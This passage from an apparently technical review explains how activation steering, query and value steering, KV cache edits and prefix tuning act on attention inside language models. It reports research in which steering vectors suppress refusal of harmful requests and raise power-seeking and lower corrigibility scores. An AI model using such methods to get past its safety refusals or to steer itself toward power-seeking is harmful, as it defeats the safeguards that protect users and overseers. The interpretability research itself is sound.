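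Freezing the values weakened steering far more. Llama still answered 99% of harmless requests, so steering had almost no effect. The attention patterns could still change in that test, and the vector could still act directly on the MLPs and the unembedding, but these effects together were not enough to make Llama refuse.

Most of the loss from freezing the values came from removing the vector's direct effect on them. Removing the vector only from the inputs to the value matrices caused a 47-point loss, 73% of the loss from freezing the values completely. The losses from values and MLPs can't be added up as shares of a whole, because many of the same effects pass through both. Their relative importance also varies by model. For harmful requests, removing the vector from the MLP inputs had the largest effect on Llama, while Gemma depended much more on the values.

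### Which connections carry the effect

Cheng and colleagues also used the attribution method described above to score individual connections inside each model. They scored the connections at each answer token where the steered and unsteered models would have chosen different words, then averaged the scores. A circuit of the highest-scoring connections, about 10% of the total in Gemma, 11% in Llama and 8% in Qwen, recovered 85% of steering's effect on the models' preferred next tokens. All the connections outside the circuit together recovered almost none of it.

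The destinations of these connections in Qwen 3 8B show how little of the strongest influence went through queries and keys.

| Destination | Share of all connections | Share of the circuit | Share of the top 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | 65.0% | 37.0% | 4.9% |
| Keys | 16.2% | 6.5% | 0.9% |
| Values | 16.2% | 29.2% | 24.0% |
| MLPs | 2.3% | 24.2% | 56.0% |
| Unembedding | 0.3% | 3.1% | 14.2% |

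Queries and keys receive 81% of all connections but only 6% of the strongest ones. They still receive over 40% of the connections in the full circuit, which means many weaker influences passed through attention scores. The frozen-pattern test is stronger evidence than these counts because it removes all these influences at once and doesn't rely on gradients.

The result did not depend on how the researchers obtained the vector. For Gemma and Llama, they also trained vectors to raise the probability of the desired responses, either on its own or relative to that of undesired responses. The vectors from different methods pointed in quite different directions (cosine similarities of 0.10 to 0.42), but their circuits overlapped by roughly 90% or more, and a circuit found with one vector worked for the others. A random circuit twice as large recovered less than 10% of the effect. Across all the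 models and vectors, queries and keys received at most 11% of the top connections. However, the freezing tests used only the vectors computed from average activations.

### What the heads write when steered

The direction that a steering vector adds to a head's output, $(s\odot\gamma)W_VW_O$, doesn't depend on the prompt. Cheng and colleagues call it the steering value vector. They multiplied these vectors by the unembedding matrix to see which words each one would make more likely. The top words included "prohibition", "forbidding" and "safety" for one head in Gemma, and "integrity" and "honesty" for another.

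These words were sometimes easier to interpret than those for the steering vector itself. One of Gemma's trained vectors gave "disambiguazione" (Italian for "disambiguation") and "httphttps", which have no obvious connection with refusal. The value matrices of individual heads turned the same vector into recognisable concepts. However, the researchers chose the clearest words from each top 20, and the full lists contain many irrelevant fragments. The method shows only what a head's output would do if it went straight to the unembedding, not how later layers would use it.

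One head in Gemma produced words related to harm only when the researchers reversed the sign of its steering value vector. They concluded that this head was removing the concept that other heads were adding.

They also tested how much of each steering vector was necessary for its effect. They measured how strongly changing each dimension would affect the output in the steered direction, then set the least useful dimensions to zero. Most of the effect remained after they removed about 85% of the dimensions in Gemma, 96% in Llama and 88% in Qwen. Vectors trained by different methods shared more of their important dimensions than expected by chance.

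A small part of Llama's steering vector was enough to suppress refusal but not to cause it. With only 9 of its 3,072 dimensions left, the vector still got past refusal on 76% of the harmful requests, compared with 85% for the full vector. But adding it to harmless requests no longer worked, and the model answered 95.5% of them.

The results above concern what happens after steering, whereas *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* examines the earlier components that produce the refusal direction. In four models, 28–48% of those components were enough to retain 88–101% of the steering effect. Attention layers provided most of the signal that distinguishes harmful from harmless requests. So attention may matter a great deal in recognising a harmful request, even if a steering vector added afterwards barely needs to redirect attention.

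Cheng and colleagues studied one concept, refusal, at one layer per model, in models with at most 8 billion parameters. They chose it partly because steering controls it unusually well, and they note that some findings may be unique to refusal.

### Vectors trained for mathematical reasoning

Sinii and colleagues studied a very different behaviour, solving maths problems. They trained their vectors with reinforcement learning. The model attempted problems, a program checked its final answers, and training adjusted only the vectors to make correct answers more likely. With a vector at every layer, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 14.3% to 42.9%, close to the 43.8% achieved by fine-tuning the whole model.

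Adding a single vector after the last block raised accuracy to 29.4%. No attention heads come after that point, so the vector can directly change only word scores. Its main effect was to make "To" more likely as the first word of the answer. Appending "To" to each prompt without steering the model raised accuracy by 10–11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the favoured word was "Step", and the effect was weaker. The vector can still influence attention in the rest of the answer by changing the first word.

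To study attention itself, the researchers moved one block earlier. A vector there passes through one attention layer and one MLP before the unembedding, and it raised Qwen's accuracy to 36.9%. They then tried adding the same vector at different points in the final block:

- Adding it after the whole block, where it could affect only the unembedding, gave a result similar to that of the last-layer vector.
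- Adding it after attention but before the MLP kept more than half of the gain.
- Adding it to the input of any single head's query or key matrix made little difference.
- Adding it to the input of one particular head's value matrix closed the remaining gap, while the other heads' value matrices had little effect.

The head whose values mattered adds a fixed vector whatever its attention pattern, so the researchers reasoned that they could get the same effect without attention. They trained a new vector to add after the attention layer, and it reached 38.8%, at least as good as the original. In Qwen, the original vector therefore seems to have worked mainly through the MLP and the unembedding, with the attention layer contributing little more than a constant.

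The results in Llama are less clear. Adding the vector after attention kept about 70% of the gain, but no single head accounted for the rest, and neither did any single query, key or value matrix. Several heads may have acted together, in which case testing one head at a time could miss an effect on their attention patterns. A vector trained after attention again did about as well as the original, with 19.9% accuracy against 20.1%. This shows that a vector can reach about the same accuracy without using the final attention layer, but the original may still have used it.

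These tests also gave attention little opportunity to matter, since only one block remained and a changed pattern there had no later heads to affect. The most effective single vectors in Qwen were in the middle of the network, around layers 14 to 16, and reached about 40%. Sinii and colleagues did not determine which route those vectors use, and describe them as harder to trace to one component.

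They tested whether vectors trained for one model also work in another from the same family. With vectors from the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the instruction-tuned version got 94% of the gain it got from its own vectors. For the 7B models the figure was 55%, and vectors from the maths version lowered the instruction-tuned version's accuracy from 35.8% to 34.8%.

Transfer also depended on the prompt template, the wording around the question. Vectors from the base Llama 3.1 8B gave the instruction-tuned version 74% of the gain when both used the same template, and no gain when the templates differed. Fine-tuning seems to preserve many of the directions these vectors use, but the experiment doesn't show whether the vectors act through attention patterns or values in the instruction-tuned model.

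### Vectors that replace worked examples

A language model can often work out a task from a few examples in its prompt, such as countries paired with their capitals. Adding a task vector to the model's activations can have a similar effect when the prompt contains no examples. Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, trained such vectors directly to make the right answer more likely. In Llama 3.1 8B, adding one of these trained vectors at the last token of a middle layer gave 83.5% average accuracy on seven tasks, compared with less than 38% for vectors taken from the model's activations on prompts with examples.

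To find out how the trained vectors worked, Yang and colleagues multiplied each one by the value and output (OV) matrices of every later attention head. They summed the results, rescaled the sum to the original vector's length, and put it into the model at the same point. This rebuilt vector recovered much of the improvement in Llama 3.1 8B, and they concluded that task vectors work mainly through OV circuits.

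The evidence for that conclusion is mixed. Rebuilding the effect worked in only four of the seven other models the researchers tried. The method also counts every head equally, although a head that barely attends to the last token would pass on very little of the vector. Most importantly, the researchers never froze the attention patterns. The rebuilt vector passes through all the later layers again, where it can change queries and keys as well as values. Its success shows that the OV circuits produce a useful direction, but not how the model uses that direction afterwards.

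A similar attempt with the MLPs recovered far less. The researchers ran each MLP on the task vector alone, ignoring how its response depends on the rest of the residual stream. Because MLPs are nonlinear, this may have missed much of their contribution.

Switching off the 10% of heads that seemed most important for the vector's effect reduced accuracy in all eight models, far more than switching off random heads did. These heads put more weight than others on the last few tokens, where the vector was. Like attention knockout, this test shows that attention matters but doesn't separate the role of attention patterns from that of values.

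Two other findings fit the value route but don't prove it. Yang and colleagues could approximate the vector's effect on the final layer with a single matrix. This would be expected if attention patterns changed little, because a head with a fixed pattern is linear in its values. Also, a vector trained on judging whether one sentence follows from another transferred only to a second task with the same answers, "true" and "false", reaching 46% accuracy there and at most 1.3% on the other tasks. This suggests that the vector mostly promoted particular answer words, which wouldn't require the model to read different parts of the prompt.

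### Tasks where the model has to look something up

The clearest contrary result comes from Wu and colleagues, who steered looped transformers through chains of links. In their language task, sentences describe who passes a letter to whom, and the model has to name who holds it after a given number of transfers. Copying only the steered attention patterns into the language model gave almost as many correct answers as full steering, while copying only the values gave none.

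Unlike an ordinary steering vector, which adds the same vector everywhere, their method passes each token's hidden state through a learned linear layer, so the change depends on what the token already contains. Different tokens' keys therefore change by different amounts, and the changes no longer cancel in the softmax.

The task probably matters too. To follow one more link, the model has to read a different sentence, and no constant added to the values could supply the right name for every prompt. The researchers also steered the smaller graph models to advance either one link or two on the same input. Swapping the attention patterns between these runs switched the model's answer. A refusal, by contrast, can begin with much the same words whatever the request. This would explain why attention patterns matter so much more for following links than for refusing, but nobody has yet tested a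 constant vector and a learned layer on the same task.

A state-tracking task shows one attention connection in more detail. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, fine-tuned language models to apply a series of moves and write down the state after each one. They then altered the internal representation of one written state without changing the text. In one version of the task, the model applied the next move to the altered state 80% of the time, compared with about 2% after random edits of the same kind.

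Blocking a single attention connection, from the altered token to the position where the model predicts the next state, removed 94% of this effect. The simplest explanation is that the model attended to the same token as before and copied different content from it, though no attention knockout can confirm this. In a second version of the task, no single component accounted for more than 24% of the effect.

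In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven models to detect an added steering vector and name its concept. The best model detected 95.5% of vectors for concepts absent from its training. In Gemma 2 9B, removing small groups of attention heads made almost no difference to detection. The researchers also predicted the change a vector would cause at the final layer and added it there directly, which gave the same probability of detection as ordinary steering. Detection therefore doesn't seem to depend on a few heads redirecting their attention. They did not separate attention patterns from values across the whole network, so many heads could still have contributed small changes.

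Most of these studies don't show how the balance changes with the strength of steering. The refusal vectors that Cheng and colleagues froze patterns for were the size of an ordinary difference between harmful and harmless prompts. Other effective vectors are much larger. Shih and colleagues steered Qwen to put verbs into the past tense and Llama to translate English into Spanish. Their vectors were 77 times as long in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama, as the typical change that correct examples in the prompt produced at the same layer. When they scaled the vectors down to the length of that change, the vectors had almost no effect. A vector's contribution to attention scores grows with its length, and the softmax turns differences in scores into exponentially larger differences in weight. Changed patterns could therefore matter much more at these strengths than they did for refusal.

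## What happens when steering acts on attention itself?

A steering vector in the residual stream reaches queries, keys, values and MLPs at once. Other methods intervene inside the attention head, and where they intervene determines which of these routes they can use.

| Intervention | Can it change attention patterns in the same layer? | Can it change what each token supplies in the same layer? |
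|---|---|---|
| Adding a vector to the queries | Yes | No |
| Adding a vector to the values | No | Yes |
| Reweighting attention towards marked text | Yes | No |
| Editing the keys of chosen tokens | Yes | No |
| Editing stored keys and values together | Yes | Yes |

These limits hold only within the layer, because a head's changed output can still alter both patterns and values in later ones.

### Vectors added to queries or values

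In *DISCO* (September 2025), Torop and colleagues computed separate steering vectors for the queries and values of each head. Like the refusal vectors, each is a difference between two averages.

The table shows their results for Llama 3.1 8B. A language model scored the first three behaviours from 1 to 4. The corrigibility questions invite Llama to be less helpful, honest or harmless, and TruthfulQA contains questions that people may answer wrongly because of common misconceptions.

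| Behaviour | Unsteered | Queries | Values | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 1.83 | 2.54 | 2.98 | 3.11 |
| Wealth-seeking | 1.71 | 2.05 | 2.43 | 2.47 |
| Corrigibility | 1.94 | 3.29 | 2.93 | 3.49 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 72.0% | 84.4% | 79.0% | 84.4% |
| TruthfulQA, written answers | 46.1% | 65.8% | 83.1% | 80.7% |

Either kind of vector could strengthen all of these behaviours on its own. Query steering did better on multiple-choice questions and value steering on written answers. Torop and colleagues suggest this is because a multiple-choice prompt contains both the right and the wrong answer, so moving attention between them can help the model choose. They did not test this explanation. Query steering was less reliable in Gemma 2 9B, where it raised power-seeking only from 1.62 to 1.73, while value steering raised it to 2.57.

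Steering vectors added to the queries could be three to eight times as strong as those added to the values before the models' text deteriorated. A single vector added to the input that queries and values share steers both at the same strength, so the values limit how strongly the queries can be steered.

### Reweighting attention towards marked text

Users sometimes want a model to pay more attention to part of a prompt, such as an instruction. *Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (2023) introduced PASTA, a method for this. In chosen heads, PASTA multiplies the attention weights on all tokens outside that part by a small number, then rescales the weights so that they sum to 1. The user first has to test the heads on several datasets to find those where this helps, according to *It Is Not About What You Say* (2024).

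In the earlier example with weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, suppose a user marks the third token and PASTA multiplies the other two weights by 0.01. The third token's weight rises to 0.91, as if its score had risen by 4.6, but what each token supplies doesn't change.

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) shows that changing a few attention patterns can change a model's answer. The researchers added a concept vector at one of ten positions, and the model had to report which one. They then forced one or two heads at the final token to put all their attention on the token after a different position. In all three models tested, the most frequent answer was this second position.

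PASTA needs the full grid of attention weights, which fast implementations of attention never store. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*, avoided this by editing the keys of marked tokens instead:

$$k_j' = k_j + g\,P k_j$$

Here $P$ keeps only the directions associated with relevance to the question, and $g$ sets the strength. The edit adds $g\, q_i \cdot P k_j / \sqrt{d_h}$ to the score, so its effect depends on the query as well as the marked token. The edit took about 0.03 seconds per prompt, compared with 1.03 seconds for PASTA.

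*PRISM-Δ* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2026) edited keys, values or both for marked text. One task was to name a person's occupation from a marked biography.

| Model | Unsteered | Keys only | Values only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 79.80% | 92.38% | 82.44% | 92.36% |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.22% | 89.62% | 79.16% | 89.12% |

Editing keys produced almost all of the gain, which makes sense for a task that depends on reading a particular passage. It also made Qwen3-4B's text less fluent, while editing values did not. Adding value edits to the key edits sometimes hurt performance. When Gemma 3 12B had to accept a new fact that contradicted its training, adding them lowered its success rate from 98.86% to 93.40%, and Ge and colleagues could not explain why. Because the edits covered many layers, the table compares where steering entered the network but doesn't isolate the effect of changed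 attention patterns across the whole model.

Too much attention to an instruction can make a model worse at the task itself. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (Kang and Kim, 2026) tested this on maths problems with formatting instructions. Without steering, the model followed the format 79.2% of the time and solved 82.7% of the problems. With PASTA at untuned settings, it followed the format 99.2% of the time but solved only 48.1% of the problems. With SpotLight, a later method that keeps a target share of attention on the instruction, it solved 38.0%.

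Kang and Kim's own method multiplies the keys of the instruction by a constant. At each step, it accepts the steered model's most probable next token only if the unsteered model also gives it a high enough probability. Otherwise it halves the number of steered layers and tries again. With this check, the model followed the format 99.1% of the time and solved 86.9% of the problems. They also found that scaling keys worked better than scaling values.

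### Editing stored keys and values

While writing, a model stores the keys and values of all the tokens it has processed in a KV cache, so that it doesn't have to recompute them at each step. In *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025) edited this cache once, after the model had read the prompt and before it began its answer.

One method, meant to make small models reason step by step, takes the keys and values at the last token of prompts whose worked examples include reasoning, and of prompts whose examples give only answers. It averages the differences between the two and adds them to the stored key and value of one token in every layer. Because only one token changes, the key edit doesn't cancel in the softmax.

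Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, rose from 74.3% to 79.3%. Its average answer length across four benchmarks grew from 160 to about 285 tokens. But longer reasoning did not always improve accuracy, which fell from 68.5% to 67.2% on the maths problems of GSM8K.

Most of the effect seems to have come from editing the values. In Llama 3.2 1B, accuracy changed little as Belitsky and colleagues varied the strength of the key edit from 0 (no edit) to 0.4. Accuracy peaked when the strength of the value edit was about 6. However, they did not try key edits nearly that strong, and all these differences were a few percentage points in one small model.

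Pustovit (2026), in *Knowledge Packs*, steered with the values alone. The steering vectors came from pairs of code samples with and without error handling. In Qwen3-8B, they raised a score for defensive programming from 0.60 to 1.93 out of 9, and all the code remained syntactically valid. Putting the examples in the prompt as text raised the score to 3.67. The test included only 15 programming tasks.

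When Pustovit edited the keys too, only 27% of the outputs were valid. Pustovit attributes this to rotary position encoding, since adding keys from different positions combines incompatible rotations.

### How query steering pulls attention off the prompt

In *Don't Lose Focus* (May 2026), Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik investigated why query steering often makes models worse at unrelated tasks. Suppose someone adds $\lambda r$ to a head's query at position $i$, where $r$ is the steering vector and $\lambda$ its strength. The score for token $j$ becomes

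$$\tilde{s}_{ij} = \frac{(q_i+\lambda r)\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}} = s_{ij} + \frac{\lambda\, r\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

Since equal shifts cancel in the softmax, what matters is how much more the score of one token changes than that of another:

$$\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{d_h}}\; r\cdot(k_j-k_{j'})$$

Attention therefore stays the same only if $r$ is perpendicular to the difference between every pair of keys. In that case, the query vector has no effect.

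Luo and colleagues call a shift in attention caused by steering *attention rerouting*. To find out when it does harm, they divided the tokens each head attends to into two groups. The *focus tokens* are the smallest set that receives 80% of the head's attention without steering, and the *tail tokens* are the rest. In prompts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 were focus tokens.

Steering often moved attention from focus tokens to tail tokens. The researchers applied a power-seeking vector to Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary prompts and measured each head's attention at each step of the answer. In 31% of cases, the total weight on focus tokens fell by at least 0.1.

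The steered model sometimes overlooked information in the prompt. One GSM8K problem gave the price of a pizza delivery as $15 and asked for the total with a tip of one fifth. The model replied that it could not answer because the prompt did not give the cost of the pizza. With a stronger vector, it wrongly claimed that 11 of 100 problems were missing information, which the unsteered model never did.

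An obvious remedy is to remove the parts of $r$ that lie along the main directions in which keys vary. When Luo and colleagues tried this, performance on other tasks recovered, but removing directions from $r$ that held as little as 20% of the variance in the keys eliminated most of the steering effect. The directions that disrupted attention overlapped heavily with those that steered the model.

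### Keeping attention on the focus tokens

Their solution, called SKOP (Steering via Key-Orthogonal Projections), tries to prevent only shifts between focus and tail tokens. Attention can still move within each group. The method has four steps:

1. Run the unsteered model on 4,000 ordinary prompts and identify each head's focus and tail tokens.
2. For many pairs of a focus token $a$ and a tail token $b$, compute the difference between their keys, $\Delta k = k_a - k_b$. Average the products of these differences to get a second-moment matrix, $\Sigma = \mathbb{E}[\Delta k\,\Delta k^\top]$. It gives the expected squared change in the gap between the two tokens' scores, $\frac{\lambda^2}{d_h}\, r^\top \Sigma\, r$.
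3. Find the main directions of $\Sigma$ (its eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues), taking enough of them to account for 90% of the total. With these directions as the columns of $U$, remove them from the steering vector: $\tilde r = r - UU^\top r$.
4. Rank the heads by $r^\top \Sigma\, r / \lVert r \rVert^2$, which measures how much the vector disturbs focus tokens for its length. Use $\tilde r$ in the riskiest 20% of heads and the original $r$ in the others.

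Suppose two focus tokens have keys (2, 1) and (2, −1), and one tail token has key (0, 0). Ignoring the scaling factor, a steering vector of (−1, 1) changes their scores by −1, −3 and 0, so both focus tokens lose attention relative to the tail token. The first coordinate accounts for 80% of the total in $\Sigma$. Removing it from the steering vector leaves (0, 1), which changes the scores by +1, −1 and 0. Steering now mainly moves attention from the second focus token to the first.

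The next table compares the two forms of query steering in Llama 3.1 8B. The first three columns measure steering, and the other four measure unrelated abilities: following instructions (IFBench), answering science questions (ARC-Challenge), common sense (HellaSwag) and maths (GSM8K).

| Method | Power-seeking | Corrigibility | TruthfulQA | IFBench | ARC | HellaSwag | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
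| Unsteered | 1.83 | 1.94 | 46.1 | 26.2 | 66.3 | 70.5 | 75.2 |
| Plain query steering | 2.55 | 3.22 | 66.1 | 11.5 | 34.2 | 38.3 | 22.5 |
| SKOP | 2.51 | 3.19 | 65.9 | 25.0 | 65.0 | 65.2 | 66.6 |

SKOP kept almost all of the steering effect and avoided most of the damage. The results for Gemma were similar, with GSM8K accuracy of 79.0% unsteered, 20.4% with plain query steering and 66.4% with SKOP. But Luo and colleagues chose the strength that steered each behaviour best, regardless of its effect on other tasks, and applied the vectors in every layer and head. Gentler steering would do less damage. They also tested GSM8K on only 100 problems, so small differences in that column are not reliable.

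SKOP's benefit depends on which directions it removes from the steering vectors, not only on making them shorter. Shortening the vectors in the risky heads by the same amount, without changing their direction, gave nearly the same truthfulness score (64.5, compared with 64.1 for SKOP), but average accuracy on HellaSwag and GSM8K was only 36.4%, compared with 62.6% for SKOP.

Another test steered only the risky heads, using either the part of each vector that SKOP keeps or the part it removes. The kept part produced 88% of the full vector's gain in truthfulness and 21% of its loss in accuracy, while the removed part produced about 20% of the gain and 63% of the loss.

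Some of SKOP's success comes from keeping the original steering vectors for most heads. Steering only those heads, 80% of the total, raised truthfulness from 46.1 to 58.2, about three fifths of the gain from steering every head.

### Long prompts

Luo and colleagues also hid a piece of information in a long text and asked the model to retrieve it while they steered it to put its answer in quotation marks.

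| Measure | Method | 1K tokens | 4K tokens | 8K tokens | 16K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct retrieval | Unsteered | 100.0% | 99.8% | 98.3% | 97.8% |
| Correct retrieval | Plain query steering | 99.5% | 89.1% | 81.7% | 72.6% |
| Correct retrieval | SKOP | 99.8% | 95.0% | 92.1% | 88.2% |
| Quotation marks | Plain query steering | 88.5% | 65.5% | 53.8% | 36.4% |
| Quotation marks | SKOP | 84.6% | 79.8% | 76.5% | 71.6% |

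Plain query steering became less effective and more harmful as the text got longer. This fits the rerouting explanation, because a longer text has more tail tokens to draw attention away from the few that matter. SKOP reduced both problems, but the model still retrieved the information less reliably than it did without steering. The experiment covered one model and one formatting instruction, and Luo and colleagues leave other behaviours and models to future work.

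They also don't know exactly how SKOP continues to steer. They hypothesize that it redistributes attention among the focus tokens, which receive most of the attention, so shifts among them can change a head's output considerably. They did not test this directly, and shifts among tail tokens or remaining shifts between the two groups could also contribute. One could test the hypothesis by restoring the original proportions of attention among the focus tokens while leaving their steered total unchanged. If the hypothesis is right, most of the steering effect should disappear.

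### Why refusal steering gave a different result

Query steering works only by changing attention patterns, whereas refusal steering kept most of its effect when Cheng and colleagues froze those patterns. The two methods differ because their vectors enter the network in different places. A vector added to the queries can affect the output only through attention patterns, so freezing all of them would restore the unsteered model exactly, whatever behaviour was being steered. A vector added to the residual stream can also act directly on values, MLPs and the unembedding.

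The two studies also answer different questions. Cheng and colleagues tested whether refusal steering needs changed attention patterns when other routes are available. Luo and colleagues studied steering that has to begin with changed patterns, and asked which of those changes are useful and which do damage. Torop and colleagues had already strengthened power-seeking and truthfulness in the same model by adding vectors to the values alone, so Luo and colleagues' results don't show that either can be steered only through attention patterns.

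It is unclear how much rerouting contributes to the side effects of steering in the residual stream. In Luo and colleagues' comparison, residual-stream steering reduced GSM8K accuracy to 14.0%, lower than plain query steering did. But it also disturbed the values and MLPs, so the drop could have come from any of these changes. Repeating Cheng and colleagues' freezing test on maths problems could help separate the causes, because any accuracy that returned with the original attention patterns would have been lost to rerouting.

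## Can a learned prefix change where the model looks?

Query steering changes a head's existing queries, and KV cache steering edits the stored keys and values of tokens already in the prompt. Prefix tuning, which Xiang Lisa Li and Percy Liang introduced in 2021, instead gives each head in every layer a few additional keys and values, placed before those of the text. Training adjusts only these additions and leaves the model's own weights fixed. Prompt tuning, a simpler version of prefix tuning, trains extra vectors only at the input and lets the model compute their keys and values in each layer.

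A learned prefix can change how a head divides its attention among the words of the text, but only in layers above the lowest one that has a prefix.

### One extra token in the softmax

Suppose the prefix is a single token. At reading position $i$ it has the score $s_{i0}$, and it supplies the content $v_0$. The scores of the text tokens are the same as before, because their queries and keys haven't changed. The softmax only gains one more term in its denominator, so the prefix receives the weight

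$$\lambda_i = \frac{e^{s_{i0}}}{e^{s_{i0}} + \sum_{k=1}^{i} e^{s_{ik}}}$$

and every text token keeps the same fraction of its old weight:

$$A'_{ij} = (1-\lambda_i)\,A_{ij}, \qquad \text{out}'_i = (1-\lambda_i)\,\text{out}_i + \lambda_i v_0$$

He, Ma and colleagues (2021) derived the formula for the output in *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning*. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) showed what it implies for attention patterns in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*. If a head at "tomato" attends more to "salad" than to any other word in the text, it will still do so with any prefix.

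The earlier example had three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0 and content of 10, 0 and −10. The table adds a prefix token with content of −20.

| Prefix | Weight on the three text tokens | Weight on the prefix | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | | 5.8 |
| Score 2 | 0.40, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.40 | −4.5 |
| Score 5 | 0.05, 0.02, 0.01 | 0.93 | −18.2 |

In every row, the first token has about 2.7 times the weight of the second, but the output still changes sign. Someone who saw only the −4.5 might think the head had shifted its attention to the third token.

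The freezing test from earlier sections would mislead here too. Forcing the head back to its old pattern gives the prefix a weight of 0, which removes it, so the whole effect would appear to come from changed attention. To find out whether the head distributes its attention across the text differently, one has to leave out the prefix's weight and rescale the remaining weights to sum to 1. Petrov and colleagues did this for a head in the first layer of Meta's LLaMA, and the rescaled attention map matched the original.

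With a longer prefix, $v_0$ becomes a weighted average of the vectors that the prefix tokens contribute. The weights depend on the query, so different inputs could in principle receive different vectors. In a ten-token prefix that Petrov and colleagues trained for GPT-2, the first layer divided its attention among the ten tokens in almost the same way for every input. The division varied more in a few other layers. Petrov and colleagues suggest that attracting attention through a prefix vector's key conflicts with supplying a useful direction through its value. This conflict would arise only where one trained vector produces both the key and the value, as in their version of the method.

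### Tasks that need a new attention pattern

Petrov and colleagues then trained small transformers on simple tasks and tried to teach them new ones with a prefix.

| Original training | New task | Prefix tuning | Changing weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort numbers in ascending order | Sort in descending order | 0% | 85% (all weights) |
| Four tasks, mixed | One of the four | 90–98% | |
| Four tasks, mixed | Sort in ascending order, then add 1 | 93% | |
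| Four tasks, mixed | Replace each number by how often it occurs | 0–1% | 92% (LoRA) |
| Translate English words into German | Translate them into Spanish | 0.18% | 94.8% (LoRA) |

The first model had one layer with one head, which read the smallest numbers first. Fine-tuning all the weights reversed this order. A prefix can't do this, and the model with a prefix got no sequence right.

The model in the second row had learned to sort in either direction and to add 1 or 2 to each number, but nothing in its input indicated which task to do, so it got each task right about a quarter of the time. Its four heads already attended to the numbers in all the orders the tasks require. The prefix only had to shift the attention layer's output in a direction that made the MLP produce one of the answers.

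The counting task is weaker evidence about attention patterns than it appears. The LoRA that succeeded changed only the MLPs of a four-layer model and left every query and key matrix unchanged, so it could alter attention only by altering the input to later layers, which a prefix can also do. The prefix had the same number of trainable parameters and scored 0%, so it was less effective at changing this model, but the comparison doesn't show that it failed because it couldn't change attention patterns directly. The translation test is also limited as evidence about attention, because it measured whether the model could memorize 4,921 words. Almost all of the prefix's few correct answers were words that English and Spanish share, such as "solar".

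Some results in deeper models don't fit the rule that a prefix can only recombine old skills. Setting to zero every number that occurs fewer than $N$ times also requires counting, yet models with 16 and 32 layers reached about 50% accuracy on this task with 100-token prefixes. Conversely, a 50-token prefix failed to make the 32-layer model perform three of the four tasks it had already learned. A failure in a deep network may therefore reflect how hard a prefix is to train as well as what it can express.

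### The layers above

The result compares one layer with and without its prefix on the same inputs. Once a lower layer has a prefix, the next layer no longer receives the same inputs. Petrov and colleagues worked this out for a simplified network without MLPs, normalization or residual connections. Write $t_i$ for the first layer's original output at position $i$, $u$ for what the prefix token supplies there, and $H$ for the product $W_Q W_K^\top$ in the second layer. Leaving out the scaling factor, the second layer's score is

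$$(1-\lambda_i)(1-\lambda_j)\,t_i H t_j^\top + \lambda_i(1-\lambda_j)\,u H t_j^\top + (1-\lambda_i)\lambda_j\,t_i H u^\top + \lambda_i\lambda_j\,u H u^\top$$

This resembles the algebra of a steering vector added at every position. If the prefix received the same share of attention everywhere, the last two terms would be equal for all source tokens and would cancel in the softmax. The second term would remain, and it is larger for tokens whose keys match the query made from $u$, so a prefix in the first layer can redirect attention in the second layer. In practice the shares differ between positions, so the last two terms can also redirect attention.

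However, a prefix can change only the size of the first term, which compares two text tokens with each other. It can make a later head favour certain kinds of token, but unlike fine-tuning the head's weights, it can't change $H$, the rule the head uses to compare tokens.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, state the theorem for a fixed query and fixed text keys and values. Under these conditions, a prefix multiplies all the attention weights on the text in that layer by the same factor. The output lies on the line segment between the output without the prefix and the output from attending to the prefix alone. This is a comparison with the original model only in the lowest prefixed layer. Li and colleagues conclude that the theorem does not rule out any behavior for the network as a whole. They also cite a later proof by Petrov's group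 that a transformer with suitable parameters and a prefix can approximate any function from sequences to sequences. The parameters of an ordinary trained model may not allow this.

Experiments on a larger model also show that a prefix's effect changes as it moves through the network. Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism*, trained prefixes for Gemma 2 2B to assign labels to online comments. They averaged the prefix's changes to the model's activations and added this average to the model without the prefix. Adding it at the last prompt token worked no better than adding a random vector of the same length. Adding it at every generated token recovered about 9% of the prefix's gain. A learned linear map that computed a separate correction from each activation in the final block recovered up to 79%. By that depth, most of the useful change depended on the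 input. Changed attention patterns or the nonlinear response of the MLPs could produce this dependence, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between them.

### The reply from deep models

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Prefix-Tuning+*, later retitled *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, that prefixes do change attention patterns in deep transformers but still perform badly. By 2025, many researchers had moved from prefix tuning to LoRA, and a common explanation was that prefixes can't change these patterns. Wang, Chen and colleagues agreed that this explanation applies to shallow transformers but rejected it for deep ones.

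Their direct evidence is a set of attention maps from the final layer of Llama 2 7B Chat. They left out the attention weights on the prefix and rescaled the rest, which is the right comparison, and the maps looked clearly different from the original model's. However, they plotted only one example from each of two datasets and didn't report the size of the change.

They instead reported how similar the activations at layer 18 in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct were to those of the original model, using a score that is 1 when two sets of activations have the same structure.

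| Method | Similarity to the original model |
|---|---|
| LoRA | 0.9978 |
| Prefix of 16 tokens | 0.8802 |
| Prefix of 32 tokens | 0.8242 |
| Prefix of 64 tokens | 0.7957 |

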